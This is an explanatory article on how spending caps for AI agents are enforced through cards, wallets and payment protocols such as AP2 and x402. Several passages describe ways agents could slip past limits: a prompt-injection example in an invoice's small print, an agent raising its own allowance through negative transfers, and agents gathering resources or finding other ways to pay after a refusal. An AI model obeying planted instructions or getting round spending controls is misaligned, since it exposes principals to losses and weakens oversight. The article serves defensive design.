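# Spending limits on AI agents, enforced through payment systems

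## How AI agents pay, and why their spending is limited

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Some tasks involve a purchase, so firms have begun to give agents card numbers, signed authorizations to pay, and wallets that hold stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, as USDC does for the US dollar. A spending cap is a limit on how much an agent may pay out, and some party or program checks it before approving a payment. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, describes corporate cards that let agents pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies, while the business keeps control through spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies.

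### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

An agent's principal is the person or firm whose money it spends, and its deployer is whoever runs it, chooses its tools and writes its instructions. For example, a small architecture firm whose drawing software costs $240 a year might pay an outside bookkeeper to manage its subscriptions with an agent. The firm is the principal and the bookkeeper is the deployer. Often one person is both, as when someone uses an agent for their own shopping.

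When the renewal falls due, the agent reads the email from the software vendor (the merchant), opens the billing page and picks the plan. It then fills in the payment form with a card number or a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set conditions. The merchant's payment processor sends a request for $240 across a payment network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, which is the bank or firm that provides the card. The issuer checks whether the card is active, whether the account has enough money or credit, whether the charge looks fraudulent and whether it would exceed a spending cap. It then approves or declines the charge, normally within seconds.

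This step is called authorisation, and it is when a cap takes effect. The money moves later, at settlement, which commonly takes one to three business days for cards, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). By then the vendor has probably extended the licence.

A stablecoin payment has no card issuer to refuse it. A wallet provider, or whoever else holds the wallet's signing keys (the secret numbers that authorise a transfer), signs the payment, and a blockchain records it. Under x402, a protocol that lets a web server charge a program, all of this happens within an ordinary web request. Stablecoins are attractive because they make small payments cheap. Jin and colleagues cite a standard card-processing price of 2.9% plus 30 cents, at which the merchant's fee on a five-cent charge would be about six times the charge itself. Without a card issuer, however, someone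 else has to be responsible for refusing payments. In self-custody, where the user holds the keys and no firm acts as intermediary, there may be nobody to do this.

### Where a limit can sit

A spending cap needs an enforcement point, a party or program that can refuse a payment. Most caps also need a counter, a record of past spending to check each new payment against. Designers have put limits in three places.

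One is a mandate, a signed digital statement of what an agent may buy or pay, and on what conditions. The architecture firm's mandate might allow software subscriptions from one specified vendor, up to $300, until the end of the year. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, relies on mandates. The signature shows that the principal agreed to the terms and that nobody has altered them since. To enforce those terms, a party handling the payment has to check the mandate and decline any payment that breaks it.

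A limit can also be attached to the card credential, so that the issuer or the network checks it at authorisation. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, as The Next Web described it in *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, uses tokenised card credentials that work for only one agent, with authorisation in real time. This lets the issuer tell the agent's charges from the owner's, which makes it easier to count the agent's spending against the limit.

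The last place to enforce a limit is the wallet. Philips (2026), an engineer at Lead Bank, a US bank that serves payment and crypto companies, argues that a wallet should keep its signing keys outside the agent's process and check each request against rules before any money moves. The rules can cover the counterparty, the amount, the rate of spending, the time window and the category of purchase, and the wallet can approve the request, refuse it or require further approval. The article is an opinion piece and reports no measurements, but the design has the advantage that an agent without the keys cannot sign a payment the wallet has refused.

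### Four kinds of limit

The limits themselves differ in what they count and in when the count starts again.

| Limit | A new payment passes only if | The counter returns to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction | the payment ≤ the limit | no counter needed |
| Window | spending so far this day or month + the payment ≤ the limit | when the next window opens |
| Session | spending so far in this run of the agent + the payment ≤ the limit | when a new run starts |
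| Lifetime | all spending so far under this authority + the payment ≤ the limit | never |

Suppose the architecture firm sets all four limits: $300 per transaction, $500 a month, $400 per run and $3,000 for the life of the authority. The agent pays the $240, the confirmation page fails to load, and the agent tries again. Philips says retry loops like this can turn a small mistake into a real expense. The second $240 payment is under the per-transaction limit, and it would bring the month's total to $480, which is under the monthly limit. But it would also bring the run's total to $480, so the $400 per-run limit blocks it.

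Suppose the bookkeeper now restarts the agent. This resets the session counter to zero, so the duplicate payment goes through. A third payment would bring the month's total to $720, so the monthly limit blocks it, but the agent can pay again on the first of the next month. If nobody notices, the agent can make twelve payments, totaling $2,880, before the $3,000 lifetime limit blocks the thirteenth.

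### Telling the agent and stopping the payment

The easiest way to limit an agent's spending is to state the limit in its prompt, the text that the model works from. The bookkeeper can write "never spend more than $300", for example. This makes overspending less likely but does not prevent it, because no separate program compares the price with the limit before the agent pays. The model produces its next step from all the text in front of it, and it may misread a price in a foreign currency, lose track of earlier payments in a long run, or treat an urgent renewal as grounds for an exception.

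A limit written in the model's instructions may also fail because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an invoice, so that the model follows them as though they came from its user. For example, an attacker could write in an invoice's small print that the limit is now $3,000. The model would receive this as text, just as it received the bookkeeper's sentence.

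An issuer's authorisation system compares the amount of each payment with a limit and does not process the small print. If the limit is $300 per payment, an attacker who has taken over the model completely can get at most $300 at a time and, if there is also a monthly limit, no more than that limit in a month.

Spending limits work only if the agent cannot get round them, either by raising the limit itself or by finding another way to pay. Philips warns that reusable card numbers and access keys get copied into scripts and turn up in systems that were not designed to hold them. Jin and colleagues examined problem reports from public software projects that connect AI agents to blockchains, and found 377 that described the kinds of engineering problem they were looking for. Missing security controls were the largest group, with 118 reports. One described a tool that could run any command on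 its host machine, and another described a server that wrote access credentials into its logs. The study used language models to sort the reports, and a missing safeguard does not mean that money was stolen. Still, an agent that can run any command on the machine where the wallet's key is stored could get round the wallet's spending rules.

A payment system can require the user to approve each purchase instead of enforcing a spending limit. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began to release in November 2026, works this way, and OpenAI expects to offer spending limits later, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

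### Two purposes of a cap

Payment companies describe caps mainly as protection for the customer. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that banks and retailers worried that a customer could overspend, that the agent could buy the wrong item, or that the customer could deny having authorised the purchase. Visa promised guardrails that included spending limits and approvals. Such caps are meant to limit the principal's loss from error or fraud, and the amount they measure, money leaving the account, is close to that loss.

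A cap may also limit resource acquisition, in which an agent gains money, computing power, data, access or labour. Unlike paper towels, some purchases could make an agent more capable. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agents, which could eventually buy things like software services and more inference (the running of AI models) on their own, within limits set by users.

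The instrumental convergence argument is the reason to worry about agents acquiring resources, whatever their task. Steve Omohundro set out a version in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012 in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent has reason to seek money, computing power and influence because they help with nearly any goal, whether that is proving theorems, selling shoes or curing patients. Agents whose final goals have nothing in common may therefore share the intermediate goal of gaining resources, even if nobody designed them to want wealth. Omohundro expected this tendency in sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems unless their designers explicitly counteracted it.

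The argument is about what would be useful to an agent, not how any particular model behaves. It is also much stronger for some goals than for others. An agent that has to renew one $240 subscription gains almost nothing from extra money or a data centre, but an agent told to grow a business as fast as possible can always use more.

A spending cap limits what an agent can do but does not change its goal. When a payment fails, the agent still has a reason to get what it tried to buy. It might report the failure and stop, ask the principal for a higher limit, look for a cheaper supplier, or look for a way that does not involve paying through that account. Which of these it does depends on its training and instructions.

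Limiting a principal's losses and limiting the resources its agent acquires can require different spending caps. A principal will sensibly set a loss cap at what it can afford to lose, which for a rich company is a great deal. If that company wants its agent to gather computing power, a cap of $10 million a month may protect its accounts but barely limit how much the agent acquires. People outside the company might want a lower cap, but they do not set it. Spending is also an imperfect measure of the resources an agent acquires, because it can get some of them without paying.

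### How much agents buy today

AI agents were buying very little in autumn 2026, by most accounts. In the busiest October week, around Halloween, they booked four Uber rides and placed about 500 Uber Eats orders, out of roughly 320 million trips and orders, or under two in a million, the German trade site etailment reported in *Uber Eats* (2026). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called it a very early phase and said that booking a ride in the app takes 50 seconds on average, which leaves an agent little time to save. DoorDash, a rival delivery company, reported a few hundred agent orders.

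The card networks also report limited agent purchases. Mastercard's chief executive said on the company's third-quarter call that these were "early days" and that agent volumes were not yet significant, though they were rising week on week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). Visa's agent transactions were also limited, though purchases between businesses looked more promising, as Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*. Even so, Visa already had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

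Many people already have AI agents, but most seem to stop short of letting them pay. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August, and that about a quarter of them use it on any given day, as KSAT reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, surveyed more than 2,500 consumers in four English-speaking countries. It found that 31% had tried a personal agent, but only 19% of those users, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, had used it at the payment stage, according to the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Salesforce* (2026). According to a separate Salesforce figure in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, about 8% of shoppers have had an agent buy something for them.

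In the same survey, only 9% of agent users gave their agent unrestricted access to their financial details, and 36% had created a separate credit card for it. The second figure is odd because it is nearly twice the share who had used an agent to pay. Some people may have created a card but not gone on to use it, or some may have answered imprecisely. A separate card doesn't limit spending by itself, but its owner can set a limit on it.

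Much larger published figures measure AI's influence on sales or traffic to retail sites, rather than purchases made by agents. Salesforce forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales over Cyber Week, 21% of the total. "Influence" includes recommendations to people who then buy for themselves, and the forecast rests partly on market assumptions that Salesforce used to extrapolate to the whole industry, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). Adobe reported a 91% rise in AI traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday, but this traffic is measured in clicks on links, according to CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026).

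Payments between programs, by contrast, are numerous and tiny. Over 30 days to early August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments in USDC on Base, one of the blockchains that carry the protocol, worth about $639,000 in total. (Online shoppers spent $15.6 billion on Cyber Monday, or more than that every four seconds on average.) The mean payment was 5.5 cents. The 16,892 buyers averaged about 689 payments and $38 each over the month. Each buyer is a paying address on the blockchain; one person can own several, and the records do not show whether a language model or a simple script decided to pay. A per-transaction limit of one dollar would have let nearly all of these payments through, however many an agent made, so a useful cap on such a buyer has to keep a running count.

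## What per-transaction, daily and lifetime limits guarantee

How much an agent can spend in a month or a year depends on which limits its principal sets. For example, a principal might allow an agent $20 per payment, $100 a day and $1,000 over the life of its authority to pay.

### Three inequalities

If a is the amount of a new payment, the per-transaction limit lets it through only when

a ≤ $20.

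Under a $20 per-transaction limit, an agent that makes n payments can spend at most $20 × n. The limit doesn't cap the number of payments, so it doesn't cap the total. An agent that made one $20 payment every second would spend $1,728,000 in a day without breaking the rule.

For the daily limit, let D be what the agent has already spent today. A payment goes through only when

D + a ≤ $100.

Under a $100 daily limit, the counter of approved spending starts each day at zero and no approval can take it above $100, however many payments the agent attempts. Over k days the agent can therefore spend at most $100 × k, which is $3,000 in thirty days and $36,500 in a year. This maximum keeps growing, at a rate the principal sets through the daily limit.

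The lifetime limit has the same form, with L for everything the agent has spent under this authority:

L + a ≤ $1,000.

L never returns to zero, so the bound doesn't grow over time. An agent that spends its full $100 every day reaches the bound at the end of the tenth day, and every later payment fails.

With all three limits in force, an agent that has made n payments over k days has spent at most the smallest of $20 × n, $100 × k and $1,000. The per-transaction limit does little to lower this maximum, since five $20 payments reach the daily limit, but it caps the loss from any single mistaken payment at $20.

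These bounds hold however the agent behaves, as long as no amount is negative. If the system accepted a payment of −$50, the counter would fall from $100 to $50 and the agent could spend another $50. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for handing work between language-model agents, reports a bug of this kind. An agent could pass part of its budget to another agent, and an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by passing on a negative sum. The next version fixed the bug.

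The total also has to cover everything the owner meant to limit. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent's payments against its owner's policies before signing them. The protocol keeps a separate limit for each digital token and does not convert between them, so an agent with a $100 daily limit in each of two stablecoins can spend $200 a day. An agent can also have several policies at once, and a payment needs to satisfy only one. If the owner sets a limit of $100 a day but forgets to withdraw an old emergency policy of $500, the real limit may be $500.

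### When the day begins

If the daily counter resets at midnight, an agent with a $100 daily limit can spend $200 in two minutes by making five $20 payments at 11:59 pm and five more at 12:01 am. All ten payments are within the rules because any 24-hour period can include parts of two calendar days, each with its own $100 limit.

A rolling limit closes this gap. The system adds up the agent's spending over the previous 24 hours, rather than since midnight, so no 24-hour period can contain more than $100 of spending. This requires some extra bookkeeping, since the system has to store the time and amount of each payment instead of a single total. It can also confuse the owner, because the allowance comes back in pieces, each one 24 hours after the payment that used it.

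Over longer periods the difference is small relative to the total. Thirty days that begin in the middle of an afternoon fall across 31 calendar days, so the calendar limit allows $3,100 and the rolling limit $3,000.

Wang's protocol combines rolling and calendar limits, with a rolling 24-hour limit, a rolling seven-day limit and a limit for each calendar month. The shorter rolling limits restrict how much an agent can spend just before and after the monthly counter resets.

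Neither kind of window prevents the full limit from being spent at once. Wang notes that if an owner restricts payments to certain hours, an attacker can queue payments for the start of those hours and use up the day's remaining budget within seconds. A $100 daily limit therefore gives the owner time to prevent a second $100 loss the next day, but probably not the first.

### Payments that arrive together

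Suppose the agent has spent $80 of its $100 daily limit and sends five $20 requests at the same moment. If the system checks all five before it records any of them, each one passes, because $80 + $20 = $100. The agent has then spent $180. Starting from zero, fifty simultaneous $20 requests would bring the total to $1,000, ten times the daily limit. The lifetime limit fails in the same way.

The fix is to check and update the counter in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first request then raises the counter to $100, and the other four fail. Programmers usually do this with a lock, so that requests are processed one at a time.

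Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested locked and unlocked counters on agents that share a budget for calls to language models. When several sub-agents drew on an unlocked counter at once, they overspent in all 30 runs, but they never did with a properly locked counter. Khan set up the experiment to provoke the fault, so the result is little evidence of how often it happens by accident. There are reports of it happening in practice. In a catalogue of 110 software reports about agent budgets, 63 of them confirmed overruns, Khan attributes 11 to the way agents delegate work to several others. Because the search looked for budget problems, these numbers can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

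A lock on one machine does not help if two machines each keep their own counter. The operator needs to either keep a shared record or divide the $100 between the machines in advance.

### Reservations, refunds and retries

Some purchases have no fixed price when they begin. A job on a rented computer costs more the longer it runs, and a question to a language model costs more the longer the answer is. To stay within the limit, the system can reserve the most the purchase could cost, then replace that amount with the actual cost afterwards.

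Suppose the agent has spent $80 and starts a job that could cost up to $15. The system reserves the full $15, which raises the counter to $95. The job ends up costing $3, so the system releases the other $12 and the counter drops to $83. A $10 purchase attempted while the job was running would have failed, even though the final total would have been within the limit.

Cautious estimates tie up more money than a job needs. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a $3 job would tie up $12 to $18. A method that learned from earlier calls lowered the median to about twice the actual cost. For the guarantee to hold, the estimate must also be a true maximum. Some reasoning models produce hidden text that is billed but not covered by the usual limit on output length, so Khan excludes them from the guarantee.

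When a job goes wrong in *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that agents run on, the system releases the reservation if it can establish that the work never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used. The design tracks resources such as model calls and computing time, not dollars, but the rule suits payments too, because a system that recorded only confirmed payments would miss one that went through just as the connection dropped. Wang's protocol is stricter with blockchain payments. It keeps the reservation once a signed payment has left the wallet, because the agent could still send the payment to the blockchain later.

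What a limit guarantees also depends on whether merchant refunds restore the allowance. If they don't, the limit caps everything the agent pays out. If they do, it caps only payments minus refunds, so an agent with a $100 daily limit can pay $100, get it back and pay another $100 the same day. That may be fine when a customer has returned a pair of shoes, but it is more of a problem when the merchant refunds in store credit, which the agent can still spend, or when yesterday's refund allows extra spending today.

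Payment systems commonly handle retries with an idempotency key, a label that the buyer attaches to a payment so that the system can recognise a second attempt. If the agent repeats a request with the same key, the system returns the first result and takes no more money. The key does not help when the agent starts a new order, as the architecture firm's agent might have done when its confirmation page failed to load. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue, with 27 of the 110 reports, although two people who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately on how to group them.

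### The APEX experiment

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) built a small system that sells data to programs one request at a time, and measured how spending limits affected it. The buyer asks for the data, receives a demand for payment, pays, and asks again with a token that proves the payment. The payments imitated UPI, India's instant bank-payment system, but no real money moved. The limits were $10 per request and $100 a day.

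The experiment compared free access, payment without limits, and payment with limits, running six scenarios twice under each. Two of the scenarios were attacks, in which the buyer reused an old token or presented an invalid one. The reported spending matches a single run of each scenario.

| Scenario | Requests per run | Spending without limits | Spending with limits | Success without limits | Success with limits |
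|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 20 | $200 | $100 | 100% | 50% |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Reused token | 10 | $100 | $100 | 0% | 0% |
| Invalid token | 10 | $0 | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| Token expiry | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated payment | 5 | $50 | $50 | 100% | 100% |
| All six | 65 | $550 | $400 | 66.7% | 52.8% |

The limits cut spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400, and the success rate fell from 66.7% to 52.8%. Both comparisons need explanation.

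No scenario exceeded the $100 daily limit. Spending totaled $400 across the scenarios, but the test setup included a command that clears the payment record between them, so each scenario could have its own $100. The 27.3% saving mostly reflects how many requests the researchers chose to make. If the ordinary scenario had contained 200 requests instead of 20, the daily limit would have saved $1,900 out of $2,000 in that scenario. The $10 per-transaction limit blocked nothing, since every request cost exactly $10.

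The 52.8% that Uddin and colleagues call the success rate for legitimate requests is the plain average of all six scenarios' rates, including the two attacks that were supposed to fail. In the four scenarios without an attack, successes fell from 45 out of 45 requests per run to 30 out of 45. The 15 refused requests were ordinary purchases that came after the money had run out. Whether refusing them hurt or helped the principal depends on whether the principal wanted the data, which the experiment could not measure.

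The paper also states a guarantee that, for any sequence of requests, including hostile ones, the total cost accepted within one budget period never exceeds the budget. The guarantee assumes that the system checks the limits before it commits a payment and that no cost is negative. The paper's threat model also assumes that an attacker cannot obtain the secret signing key, change the server's code or edit the payment record.

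Those assumptions are not quite enough, because five simultaneous $20 requests could each pass the check before any of them was recorded, and the total would still reach $180. The limits are guaranteed only if the system checks and records each payment in a single step, and none of the six scenarios tested simultaneous requests. For the experiment, each payment request also carried a field that set whether the limits applied. In a real deployment, an agent that could edit that field, or send the command that clears the record, would have no limit.

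The experiment shows that the program enforcing the limit refuses the eleventh $10 request of the day when requests come one after another. A Python script made the requests, not a language model, so the experiment provides no evidence about what an AI agent does after a refusal.

### What the counter never sees

An agent can get resources in six ways, and a spending cap limits the cost of only one of them. Even a perfect counter therefore records only some of what the agent acquires.

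| Source | Example | What the cap misses |
|---|---|---|
| Metered purchases (the counter records them) | $20 of computing time on the capped card | The value of the purchase |
| Unmetered purchases | The same computing time, paid from a second account | The payment, which another party approves |
| Credit | A server that bills at the end of the month | The debt, until a payment falls due |
| Earnings and exchange | Selling a report, or swapping data for computing time | Money coming in, and trades without money |
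| Gifts | A free trial or a donated dataset | Everything, as there is no payment |
| Taking | Using a stolen access key | Everything, as there is no payment |

The total value of the resources an agent gains, R, is the sum of six amounts, one for each row. The $1,000 lifetime limit caps the cost of the first but does not limit the other five. An agent could stay within its limit forever while R grew, or spend the full $1,000 and gain very little.

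The first row alone does not cap the value of what an agent can buy, because a purchase can be worth far more than it costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, at the task length where the models succeed about half the time. If that holds, $100 spent on a model could buy work for which people would charge around $3,300. The ratio depends heavily on the task, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. Still, a principal who thinks of the daily limit as "about an hour of a consultant's time" may greatly underestimate what the agent can buy.

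### Whether $100 buys more each year

The amount an agent can buy within a dollar limit can also change over time. If AI gets cheaper, an agent with the same $100 a day can buy more AI reasoning each year, though how much more is disputed.

The highest current estimate is that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. It comes from Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. They tracked the lowest cost at which any available model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and game skills. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from a test of doctoral-level science questions. A score that cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025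 cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. At the first price, $100 would buy about 330 answers, and at the second, about 250,000.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token (a short piece of text, the usual unit for charging) fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

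*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much smaller decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and finds that the price per token, at constant capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: about 10% to about 59%). All of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money, while the price of any one model barely changed.

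| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in one year | What $100 buys, at the previous year's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given test score, counting tokens used | 13-fold | $1,300 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold | $500 to $1,000 |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | Posted price per token across the market | about 40% | about $167 |
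| Zhu, same models over time | Posted price per token of each model | about 7% | about $107 |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, and it counts the tokens each model needs. Zhu averages over the whole market, including many models that such a buyer would never choose. The studies also cover different periods. These differences may not explain everything, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies suggest.

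Zhu's data can't settle whether Epoch AI is right, either. Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, and the latest version of the paper withdraws an earlier result on this point. The task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. Epoch AI's figure has weaknesses too, because developers may tune models to well-known tests and customers don't switch supplier every time a cheaper model appears.

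Since 2023, a fixed limit has very probably come to buy more AI work at any given level of ability, provided the agent is free to choose its model. It is less certain that this will continue every year. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, and Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new but by 32% a quarter two years later, which is still almost a fivefold fall in a year. The trend is different for an agent that always uses the best model, because Redwood Research notes that the cost per task of leading models has risen sharply as they take on longer work. All these estimates cover only AI models, not the price of hiring people or buying data.

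A principal who only wants to limit losses can ignore falling AI prices, because the cap still limits losses to the same dollar amount. A principal who wants to limit what the agent can acquire would have to keep lowering the cap. To hold the amount of AI work constant over one year, they would have to cut a $100 daily limit to about $60 on Zhu's main estimate, or to about $8 on Epoch AI's. A lifetime limit has the same problem if the authority never expires, because an agent that leaves its $1,000 unspent for a year may be able to buy several times as much AI work with it. An expiry date would limit how long the agent could wait.

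## Limits written into agent payment protocols

An agent's purchase passes through several firms' programs, and the other firms' programs can't read a limit stored with one firm unless the firms agree on how to write it. A payment protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that can include a standard way to write limits. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts limits in mandates that the user signs before leaving the agent to shop on its own. Under x402, the buyer signs each payment separately, and each signature limits only that payment.

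### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 organisations, including American Express, Coinbase, Mastercard and PayPal, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. The early version had three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate set the conditions for a purchase made while the user was absent, a cart mandate recorded the user's approval of a particular cart, and a payment mandate went to the firms handling the payment.

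In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which has only checkout and payment mandates and adds a full procedure for purchases made while the user is away. At the same time, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system developed with Google. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

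The FIDO Alliance (2026) assigned the payment specifications to a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. Another group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents in general. FIDO treats AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points that its members will review and develop, so the eventual standard may differ from version 0.2. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* still lists the payment specifications as in development.

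AP2 is also an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of a purchase, such as the catalogue and the checkout. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension takes effect only when both the merchant and the agent's platform support it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of version 0.2 to examine for *Beyond the Mandate* and had to build their own, so AP2's guarantees are so far mostly those of a written specification.

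### A purchase while the user is away

The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase of limited-edition trainers. The user will pay up to $200, and the pair costs $199.

1. The user tells the agent what to buy. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which lists the acceptable items and merchants, and an open payment mandate, which limits what it may pay. They are "open" because they do not yet refer to a particular order.
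2. A trusted surface, such as a wallet app, shows both drafts to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, which lets others recognise signatures made with the agent's private key. No other program can use the mandates, and the user can now leave.
3. The agent finds the trainers, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout that states the item and the price.
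4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the user's payment details. The credential provider checks the signatures and whether the $199 payment meets the user's conditions. If it does, the firm returns a payment token for this purchase.
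6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that the items meet the user's conditions, then asks its payment processor to charge the token.
7. The payment processor checks that the token covers this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

Ordinary program code must make the decision in each of these checks, even if the merchant or credential provider uses a language model to communicate. If the code doesn't recognise a type of condition, it must treat that condition as failed. A merchant or credential provider that can't verify a condition can also bring the user back to approve the order directly.

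For the signature in step 2, AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent use its own key instead of the user's, once the user has consented. This is simpler, but merchants and credential providers then have to trust that company to show the user the real terms and to keep the key away from the agent.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The mandates in the sample expire after an hour, which is long enough to buy a pair of shoes already on sale but not to wait for a price to fall.

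### Amount range, recurrence and budget

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines three constraints that can limit an agent's spending. One is the amount range, which sets a maximum and an optional minimum for each transaction. The payment must be in the same currency as these amounts.

Recurrence lets the agent use one mandate for several payments. It sets a frequency, such as daily, monthly or on demand, and can set a maximum number of uses. A payment passes if enough time has gone by since the mandate was last presented and the agent has uses left.

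A budget limits the total of all payments under the mandate. Its definition gives no date for resetting the running total, so the limit applies for the mandate's lifetime.

Suppose a principal signs a mandate with a $1,000 budget and monthly recurrence, and the agent tries to make three payments.

| Date | Payment | Spent before | Total if approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | $400 | $0 | $400 | Approved |
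| 3 February | $350 | $400 | $750 | Approved |
| 3 March | $300 | $750 | $1,050 | Refused |

A principal could easily take "$1,000" and "monthly" to mean $1,000 a month. Under that limit, all three payments would pass, and the agent could spend up to $3,000 over the three months. In AP2, "monthly" only sets how far apart the payments must be. The agent could still spend $250 in March, but that would use up the budget. A $50 payment on 10 January would have failed because it came too soon, even though $600 of the budget was left.

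To let an agent spend up to $1,000 a month, the principal could combine monthly recurrence with an amount range of up to $1,000. This permits only one payment each month, so the agent couldn't split the money between two suppliers. For more flexibility, the principal could issue a new mandate each month with a $1,000 budget, on-demand recurrence and AP2's execution date constraint to confine payments to that month.

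Two firms could apply the same AP2 mandate differently because some details are unclear. AP2 doesn't specify whether a month is a calendar month or a number of days. The maximum number of uses must be greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", but AP2 doesn't make clear whether these include the payment under review. If a firm counts only earlier payments, a mandate with a maximum of 12 uses allows a thirteenth, because 12 ≥ 12. The budget rule also has no step for subtracting refunds, so on a plain reading they don't restore the allowance.

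### Who keeps the total

A firm can check an amount range with only the mandate and the payment, but to check a budget it also needs to know what the agent has already spent. Someone has to keep a running total of that spending, because the signed mandate doesn't change as the agent spends. The signature proves that the user agreed to a budget of $1,000, but after the agent has spent $750, the mandate still shows $1,000, and anyone seeing it for the first time would conclude that the whole budget is available.

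The budget's definition requires "tracking the total amount spent" but doesn't specify who does it. Under AP2's verification rules, the credential provider must check that the payment meets all the constraints in the open payment mandate before releasing a payment token. Where a card network takes part, it must do the same. Neither can check a budget without a running total, so in practice the credential provider has to keep one or have reliable access to one.

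The agent also keeps a record by storing its receipts, and it is supposed to reduce what it can still do under the mandate after each successful transaction. This record can help the agent avoid requests that would fail, but it can't replace a counter that the agent is unable to change, because AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that every agent is a potential attacker.

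Software that checks mandates doesn't always track how much an agent has already spent. FARIGATE, a vendor whose product verifies AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence constraints as evidence but lists its own enforcement of them as future work. A firm that relied on this check alone could confirm that a user had agreed to a $1,000 budget and still approve payments totaling well over that amount.

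Even a well-kept running total can miss payments if more than one firm handles them. A mandate can allow several payment methods, and AP2's example lists a card and a UPI account. If a different credential provider handles each method and keeps its own total, an agent with a $1,000 limit could spend $1,000 through each.

EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, is working on this problem. In September 2026 it invited comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. EMVCo notes that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may require a shared "state", a record that persists as different firms handle a purchase. The draft proposes "Intent Services", through which firms could register what a consumer has authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a payment. If such a service kept the running total, a credential provider could see the $750 that the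 agent had spent through another provider.

The consultation closed on 30 September, and EMVCo was still developing the framework in early October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The draft may lead to a specification, but until firms adopt one, they have to arrange any shared counter among themselves. The counter would also have to respond within the few seconds card authorisation takes.

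### When mandates overlap

The user who wanted one pair of trainers signed an amount range of up to $200 but no budget. Suppose the agent signs closed mandates for two orders of $199. Each is within the range, so if both go through, the agent has spent $398 under an authorization meant for one pair.

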